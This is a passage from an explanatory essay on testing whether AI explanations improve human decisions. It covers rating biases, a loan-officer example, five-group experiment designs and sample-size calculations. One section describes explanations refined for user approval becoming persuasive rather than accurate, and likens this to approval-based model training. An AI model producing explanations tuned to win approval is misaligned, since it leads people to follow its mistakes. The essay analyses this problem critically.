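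People also keep using tools they don't much like. In *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026), students' intention to go on using AI was higher than their satisfaction with it in all four areas of life the researchers asked about. Their intention was closer to how useful they found it. But people don't always intend to use tools they find useful. *The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice* covers seven studies of AI or decision support. Doctors rated the tools as useful in six of the studies, but they didn't rate them as easy to use or clearly intend to use them in any of the seven.

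Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, found 132 factors that affect whether hospital clinicians accept and use these systems. Satisfaction is one of them, along with others such as staffing, time pressure and how well the system fits the working day. A satisfaction score is therefore a rough early guide to whether clinicians will use a system, and is most useful before launch, when designers have no usage logs.

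Ratings also depend on who answers. Only clinicians who had used the Mayo aids rated them. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, 29 physicians and medical students tried an AI assistant, but only 16 completed the final questionnaire. Their recommendation score was 81.2, with 13 enthusiastic and none negative. If the other 13 participants were neutral, the score would be 44.8, and if they all disliked the assistant, it would be zero.

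### Reasons that people can follow and contest

Some reasons for collecting user ratings have nothing to do with accuracy. A bank may owe a refused applicant reasons that she can follow and dispute, even if they don't make its decisions more accurate. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes a similar duty, requiring lenders to give people they refuse the specific reasons or tell them how to request them.

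Suppose the bank's AI counted a debt that an applicant repaid years ago. She can send proof of payment if the explanation identifies the debt, but she won't know what to send if it mentions only an unfavourable "repayment profile". A bank that measured only its officers' accuracy might never find out that its letters were useless to applicants, who are well placed to report the problem.

Her approval is weaker evidence than her complaint, because she may think she understands the letter when she doesn't. A plausible but unfaithful letter could satisfy her and lead her to dispute a fact that made no difference to the decision. The bank would need to check that its reasons are faithful and ask applicants what they would have to prove to change the decision. Ratings can't replace either check, but they can show that people find the letters baffling or insulting, which matters even if the letters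 are accurate.

### Finding out what is wrong with an aid

Users can also report problems that don't show up in an accuracy score. At the Mayo Clinic, they reported that the diabetes aid was slow to load and "a bit clunky" to navigate. One asked for laminated cards. Others wrote that they often forgot the statin aid existed, or that it seemed to understate the benefits of statins. One clinician complained that patients never chose a statin after seeing it, which may reflect the clinician's aims more than a flaw in the aid.

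Written comments can pick up faults that ratings miss. Before the main experiment in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku (2026) tried out some explanations on 12 people, who rated them 3 out of 3 for clarity on average. The trial also collected comments, and it still led to a clearer label and a correction to one of the English sentences.

### When ratings track what people can do

Munduku's main experiment is one of the better cases for user ratings. Its 122 participants first wrote about four everyday situations, such as choosing a phone plan, and a program estimated which kinds of information, such as price or location, each person gave most weight to. They then read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Everyone saw the same six sentences about each one, but in different orders. After the text disappeared, they answered two questions about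 it and said whether they had understood it.

| Sentences ordered by | Correct answers | Agreed that they understood |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own earlier writing | 86.5% | 63.1% |
| A language model that had the person's profile | 73.0% | 44.3% |
| Another participant's writing | 66.0% | 32.8% |
| The average of the other participants | 63.9% | 34.4% |

The best and second-best orders could be identified from the ratings, and the bottom two were nearly tied on both measures. One likely reason is that people were judging whether they had grasped a few plain facts, and the illusion of explanatory depth is much weaker for facts than for mechanisms. The order had no reliable effect on whether people would accept the recommendation, so the result applies to comprehension and memory, not decisions.

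People also gave these ratings after answering the questions, without being told their scores. Answering may have shown them what they had missed. But the experiment didn't collect ratings beforehand, and Chromik and colleagues' online participants clearly lowered their ratings only after seeing their test results.

How well ratings track accuracy also seems to depend on the quality of the explanation. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings were related to accuracy only among people who saw fully correct explanations. If that holds elsewhere, ratings would be least informative about flawed explanations, which are the ones designers most need to find.

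Ramnarayan and colleagues compared ratings of a website's advice with the performance of doctors at work. After each consultation, before they could know how the case would turn out, the doctors rated how useful the advice had been. These ratings had a correlation of .28 with how much the doctors' diagnoses had improved, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in improvement.

People who learn how their decisions turned out can give better-informed ratings. In Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment, where people saw their errors during the test, those who had done better were more satisfied with their practice. Clinicians who see the same patients for years may also get such feedback. *Priorities Wizard* reports on a primary care system that improved patients' outcomes. Of the clinicians surveyed, 98% believed it had improved their patients' control of cardiovascular risks. They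 may have seen the improvement themselves, or they may simply have liked the system, which 93% said saved them time.

Loan officers can rate a decision aid more accurately when they learn which loans defaulted, but the bank then has the same information and can calculate the officers' accuracy without their ratings. Ratings would be most useful where nobody learns who was right, but users there have the least evidence for their ratings.

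### Could the bank just require the better aid?

If the bank made Aid B compulsory, and officers used it as carefully as volunteers do, it would add 5 points to accuracy instead of 1.5. Careful use is hard to ensure, since an officer who opens an explanation only because the software requires it can click past it. Newton and colleagues found that studies of systems at least five years old reported that clinicians had found ways to work around the systems' limitations.

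Designing for use is more promising, and it may not require an aid that people like more. Kouri and colleagues checked 52 features of the systems in their review, including whether a system gave its reasoning and whether users had found it easy to use. Only two significantly predicted use in their final analysis. One was whether the developers had checked that the patient data the system needed were available and good enough. The other was whether they had dealt with other obstacles to the intended behaviour, such as the cost of a drug. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and only seven of the 58 systems in it had the second feature, but it suggests that the bank might get officers to use Aid B by making sure its data are available and good enough.

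Designers often rely on users' opinions. Mann, Hess and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive design of a clinical decision support tool*, report that clinicians widely adopted an earlier tool that the team had designed around its users. This supports asking users what gets in their way, even if they misjudge whether the tool improves their decisions.

The more serious objection is that greater use can increase harm as well as benefit. If an aid lowers accuracy by 3 points in the cases where officers use it, the bank's overall accuracy falls by 0.9 points when they use it in 30% of cases and by 2.4 points when they use it in 80%. If satisfaction raises use, a well-liked but misleading aid does more damage than one that officers ignore. The people who liked Correll and colleagues' discriminatory model best also followed its mistakes most often. So the bank should rank aids by likely use only after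 it has evidence that they help.

### Misjudging one's own preferences

Asking people what they prefer can mislead designers, even when preferences are all the designers want to know. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handle email at work saw pairs of invented emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI help them answer. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Each person made 15 choices and then ranked these four features by how much they had mattered.

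On average, people ranked urgency highest of the four features, just ahead of effort (mean ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, where 1 is the top). But urgency had almost no correlation with which emails they chose, while effort had a correlation of .597. A simple rule that weighted the features by people's own rankings predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, slightly fewer than one that weighted all four equally (58.9%). A rule based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3% correctly.

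The researchers suggest that wanting help with an urgent email sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort, and that urgent emails are easier to remember. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66% of their comments afterwards. The later comments each covered nearly three times as many topics, which makes the increase less striking.

Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. People ranked effort and urgency almost equally, the correlations are based on only 16 emails, and the best rule beat the worst by less than four points. The best rule's weights also seem to come from the same choices it then predicted, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

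The finding still matters for explanations, because designers often ask people why they prefer a particular explanation or when they would want to see it. A user who correctly reports that a page loads slowly may still be wrong about why they avoid it. Watching what people choose avoids relying on their stated reasons, but it doesn't show whether they chose well. Lai and colleagues' participants never saw a draft, so their choices can't show whether the AI's help would have improved their emails.

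## How can a designer test whether an explanation improves decisions?

The explanation people prefer and their reasons for preferring it don't show whether they decide well, so a designer has to measure their decisions. Surveys are quicker, but a team that uses them can easily get into the habit of rating several versions, keeping the favourite and rating new versions of it.

### Following the ratings

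Suppose a bank's team starts with Design B from the earlier example, which officers rated 3.6 out of 5. Its explanations include reasons for and against each recommendation and a warning when a file is incomplete. The team drops the reasons against, and the rating rises to 3.9. It then changes "may indicate a higher risk" to "indicates a higher risk", and the rating rises to 4.1. Finally, it lists first the reasons officers would have given themselves, and the rating reaches 4.3. The result is Design A, and officers using it decide correctly in only 25% of the cases where the AI is wrong, compared with 55% for Design B.

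The team did not set out to mislead anyone. It chose a shorter explanation in one round, a more confident one in another and one that expressed more agreement in a third, and each new round started from the previous winner. Training a model on approval selects for persuasiveness in much the same way, except that here the team picks the winner. Some of the changes might have helped, since a short explanation is easier to check. But a warning matters mostly when the AI is wrong, and officers who usually see good recommendations may find it a nuisance.

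In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged claims with AI advice written in eight styles, then ranked the styles. They preferred Alternative Framing to every other style, but it did not reliably improve accuracy. Oracle improved accuracy the most but ranked in the middle, so a team that kept only the favourite would have discarded the style that helped most. The rankings were still somewhat useful, because a deliberately misleading style came near the bottom.

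Ratings are also noisy. Voorhees (2021), in *System Explanations*, reports that more than half of the explanations in one set received both a poor rating and a good one, and that 32 received every rating from "Very Poor" to "Very Good". With a few raters per version, a team may be choosing between versions partly by chance.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most researchers who propose explanation methods don't seem to test them on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported a test with people.

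The true share is probably higher, because the search phrases did not include "user study". Peters and Carman searched for that phrase in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) and collected 220 user studies published by July 2022. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about a fifth of which included tests with users. The share therefore depends heavily on which papers a reviewer counts, but most methods are untested in all of these counts.

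Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Some researchers only asked people whether they thought a method was explainable, yes or no. Others compared their explanation with one that had obvious faults, such as grammatical errors. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) found a similar pattern in research on recommendation systems. Researchers strongly favoured tests of correctness, which check whether developers built a system to its specification, over tests of effectiveness, which check whether it works as intended in the real world. According to *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* (Werner, 2025), 88% of the papers used case studies and 63% compared systems, but only 19% surveyed users and 4% evaluated a system in operation.

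### Choosing the cases, the people and the AI

To test its designs, the bank should have officers make their usual decision on cases where it knows the right answer. It could use old applications whose borrowers have since repaid or defaulted. But Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) note in *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a seminar of explainable AI researchers, that a bank can't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. So the test covers only the kind of applicant the bank already accepts. Where no outcome exists, experts can supply the answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), three car experts independently judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable.

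The participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation. Raees and Papangelis warn that studies of reliance depend heavily on lay people and crowd workers. If the intended users, such as loan officers, are hard to recruit, people with some relevant experience are better than students. Mishra and colleagues, for example, recruited only people who had bought or evaluated used cars.

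Participants also need to know what counts as a good decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find biased decisions. The researchers gave at least one group of participants enough information to work out the best decision in only ten of them. A loan officer who doesn't know how often the AI errs, or that a default costs the bank more than a lost customer, may make the wrong decision without being biased.

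About a third of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI. The bank should test with its real AI and pick past cases at random, so that the AI makes its usual mistakes at its usual rate. Stumpf and colleagues suggest about three mistakes in 20 cases for one of their example studies, because people may quickly stop trusting an AI that makes many. A bank whose AI is wrong a quarter of the time should measure that loss of trust as part of its test.

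### Five groups

The bank then assigns officers at random to five groups, all of which judge the same applications.

| What officers see besides the application | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows how well officers decide without AI |
| The AI's answer | Shows how much the answer alone helps |
| The answer and an empty explanation | Shows the effect of having any explanation |
| The answer and Design A | Shows whether the content of Design A adds anything |
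| The answer and Design B | Shows whether the rival design does better |

Designers are most likely to leave out the group with the empty explanation, although people have sometimes been as satisfied with empty explanations as with real ones. One of the studies reanalysed in *Explanations are a Means to an End* shows why the group matters for accuracy too. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7. Without the random highlights, a designer would have credited the whole gain to the content of the explanation. (The two estimates are uncertain enough that the difference between them could be chance.)

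The bank must also decide whether officers should give their own answer before they see the AI's. Asking for their answer first shows exactly when they switch to the AI's, but it also works as cognitive forcing, meaning it pushes them to think through the case themselves. If the bank's software will show the AI's answer at once, the test should as well.

### Scoring the AI's right and wrong answers separately

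Mishra and colleagues' experiment shows that an overall score can hide details. They asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was wrong about four of the cars. Everyone saw the AI's overall answer. Some also saw its separate answers based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, some also saw a written explanation, and some saw both additions.

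| What participants saw | Accuracy, all cars | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall answer | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| With the separate answers | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.4% |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 71.9% | 40.0% |
| With both | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

The fullest display is the best by the first column. The other two columns suggest that it mainly made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not the AI was right. That is a net benefit with any AI that is right more than about 47% of the time, if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. But all four groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer. The experiment had no group without AI and no empty explanation, so it can't show whether the AI helped or whether the content of the explanations mattered.

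In a discussion on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman described a drawback of scoring decisions by whether the answers were right. Suppose an officer correctly judges that the AI is more likely to be right than she is and follows it, but the AI turns out to be wrong. Most researchers would count this as overreliance, although she made the best decision she could at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead proposes comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, based on how often that decision-maker would side with the AI when the person and the AI disagree. Scoring by right answers is less of a problem when comparing two designs, because unlucky cases affect both groups alike.

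The bank should also record how long decisions take. Marusich and colleagues found that persuasive explanations left accuracy unchanged but made decision times longer and more variable.

### Measuring claimed and shown understanding

Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both what people think they understand and what they can do, then comparing the two. This is easier when both measures use the same units. After the loan decisions, officers could predict the AI's recommendation on 20 new applications and estimate how many they got right. Suppose officers who saw only the AI's answers estimate 12 and get 11 right, while those with Design A estimate 16 and get 12 right. The Design A officers have learned slightly more about the AI, but they overestimate their understanding by four applications instead of one.

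The officers should make this estimate and rate the explanation before they see their scores, then rate the explanation again afterwards. The first rating shows what the explanation leads people to believe, and the second is better informed because the officers know their scores by then. If ratings fall sharply from the first to the second, as they did for Chromik and colleagues' online participants, the bank should worry that officers at work may overrate the explanation, because they may wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid.

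### How many decisions the test needs

Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each group then needs about this many cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, when the AI was wrong, people still decided correctly 63% of the time if its explanations used examples and 48% of the time if they listed ingredients. To detect a difference of that size, a designer needs 7.84 × (0.2331 + 0.2496) / 0.15², or about 170 cases per group in which the AI is wrong. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If the AI errs one time in four, the designer needs about 670 decisions per group.

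Smaller differences take far more cases to detect. Distinguishing 53% accuracy from 48% on the cases the AI gets wrong takes about 1,560 such cases per group, because cutting the difference to a third multiplies the number of cases needed by about nine. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, that means about 6,250 decisions per group. A 5-point gain on the AI's mistakes would then add only 1.25 points to overall accuracy, though it may still be worth detecting if each mistake is expensive.

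In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the AI's mistakes was 43.8% with the overall answer alone and 35.4% with the fullest display. According to the formula, detecting a drop of that size takes about 530 error cases per group. The experiment had 240, so it was likely to miss such a drop. Its test across the four groups found no reliable difference on those cases, but this doesn't show that the fuller displays were harmless.

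All these numbers assume that every answer is independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. An officer who accepts everything will miss all five of the AI's mistakes in a set of 20 applications, so her fifth miss tells the bank little that it didn't know after the first. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of error cases each person judges and r is the correlation between answers from the same person. With five error cases each, the number of people needed per group is roughly:

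| Correlation between one person's answers | To tell 63% from 48% | To tell 53% from 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 people | 313 people |
| 0.1 | 47 people | 438 people |
| 0.2 | 61 people | 563 people |

Having each person judge more applications reduces the number of people needed, but only to a limit. With a correlation of 0.2, the first comparison needs at least 34 people per group, however many applications each person judges.

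The correlation is hard to guess in advance, and a small pilot would give a better estimate. Someone who accepts every answer from the AI does well when it is right and badly when it is wrong, so their overall score looks ordinary even though they respond to all of its mistakes in the same way. The correlation therefore need not be near zero, even though Mishra and colleagues found almost no difference between participants in overall accuracy beyond what luck would produce. They also found large differences between cars, and the AI was wrong on only 16 of the 64 cars in their pool, so the bank should use many different applications as well as many officers.

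The required sample size depends on the task as much as on the formula. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) estimated that detecting differences in accuracy between six conditions would take a sample of 154 with data on credit applicants in Germany, but 22,395 with another dataset. Both estimates are based on differences observed in a first study, and those differences are uncertain, so it is safer for a designer to calculate the sample size from the smallest improvement in accuracy worth having.

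Of the 220 studies Peters and Carman reviewed, 88% gave no reason for the number of participants, and 68% drew conclusions about users or people in general. The bank should also name its main comparison before it starts, because five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons and one of them may well look significant by chance.

### What an ideal user could gain

An affordable test can't detect a tiny improvement in decisions. Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman therefore argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers should work out how much an explanation could improve decisions before showing it to anyone. To do this, they imagine an ideal user who knows exactly how the facts of a case relate to the outcome and always makes the best decision.

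Suppose 80% of loan applicants repay. With no information about individuals, the ideal user approves everyone and is right 80% of the time. With the full application files, the ideal user is right only 87% of the time, because some defaults are unpredictable. Information about individual applicants can therefore raise accuracy by at most 7 points. Now suppose loan officers who see the AI's answer without an explanation are right 84% of the time, and that an ideal user who saw only the officers' answers could do no better. An explanation could then add at most 3 points.

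The ideal user would gain nothing from an explanation of this kind, because it is calculated from the applicant's file and the AI's answer, which that user already has and uses perfectly. Explanations can help only because real people miss things in the file, and they can't raise anyone above the ideal user's 87%.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) suggests using this kind of limit in sample-size calculations. In the example, a test would need about 2,200 decisions per group to detect an explanation that produced the full 3-point gain, and about 9,000 to detect one that produced half of it. The bank might reasonably skip the test or look for a decision where officers have more to gain.

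In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman proposes that before running an experiment, researchers check that information about individual cases could improve decisions enough to matter, and that people aren't already using most of it. They then measure any gain as a share of the improvement that was possible. This reasoning fits the two studies that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, which left plenty of room for explanations to help. When people judged whether a product review was positive, the explanations held almost no useful information beyond what people's own answers already reflected, and the measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The researchers write that their method would have predicted the second result, but they made the calculation after the studies were over, so it is weaker evidence than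 a prediction made in advance.

The ideal user's score is also an estimate, and the bank would need many past loans with known outcomes to make it. With pictures or long texts, a computer can memorise cases and make a perfect score look possible. To reduce this risk, Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar cases and check the result on cases they set aside. If officers also know things that aren't in the file, for example from meeting the applicant, the estimate has to include their decisions as a source of information.

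A more basic limit is that the ideal user cares only about what the bank scores. A reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who approves an applicant after learning that the AI expected the applicant to have less job security because the applicant was trans. That decision might lower the officer's accuracy score but still be right. Hullman agreed that explanations can be valuable when the bank has defined the decision badly.

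The same calculation can guide the design of an explanation. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard chart of highlighted factors to show which facts carry information that people tend not to use in their own decisions. In an online experiment, people who saw the new chart beside the standard one reduced their errors more than people who saw only the standard chart or no explanation.

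### Cheaper versions of the test

Testing lay people is not very expensive. Mishra and colleagues paid £2.50 each for a session of about 17 minutes, or £600 for all 240 people. Professionals are the costly part. Five groups of 61 loan officers make 305 people, more than many banks could spare, but there are several ways to reduce the number:

- Drop groups. If the bank will use the AI whatever happens, it can do without the group that has no AI. Comparing one new design with the answer alone and with an empty explanation takes three groups, or 183 officers.
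- Let each officer use both designs, in random order, as Buçinca and colleagues did. Each person then serves as their own comparison, though what they learn from the first design may affect how they use the second.
- Include more of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong on ten of the 20 applications instead of five, the 61 officers per group fall to about 47. The bank can then work out overall accuracy from the AI's real error rate, but officers may grow warier than they would be at work.

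A designer can also test in stages. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) recommends narrowing down the candidates with noisy evaluations that need few resources, then running user studies on those that remain. The early evaluations might use computed scores or AI models that stand in for people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* repeated five human studies with 14 AI models in place of the participants. In the study about improving an AI system, 12 of the 14 tended to rank the explanations as people had, but the agreement was clearly better than chance for only five models.

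The paper compares the models to badly adjusted thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if the difference in temperature is larger than the difference in their errors. By the same reasoning, the models are least reliable when the difference between explanations is small. Small differences also take the most people to detect, so AI stand-ins would save the least money where a human test costs the most. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people from four countries in tests of AI agents, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable substitutes. A bank could reasonably use simulated users to discard an explanation that does very badly, but not to choose between Design A and Design B.
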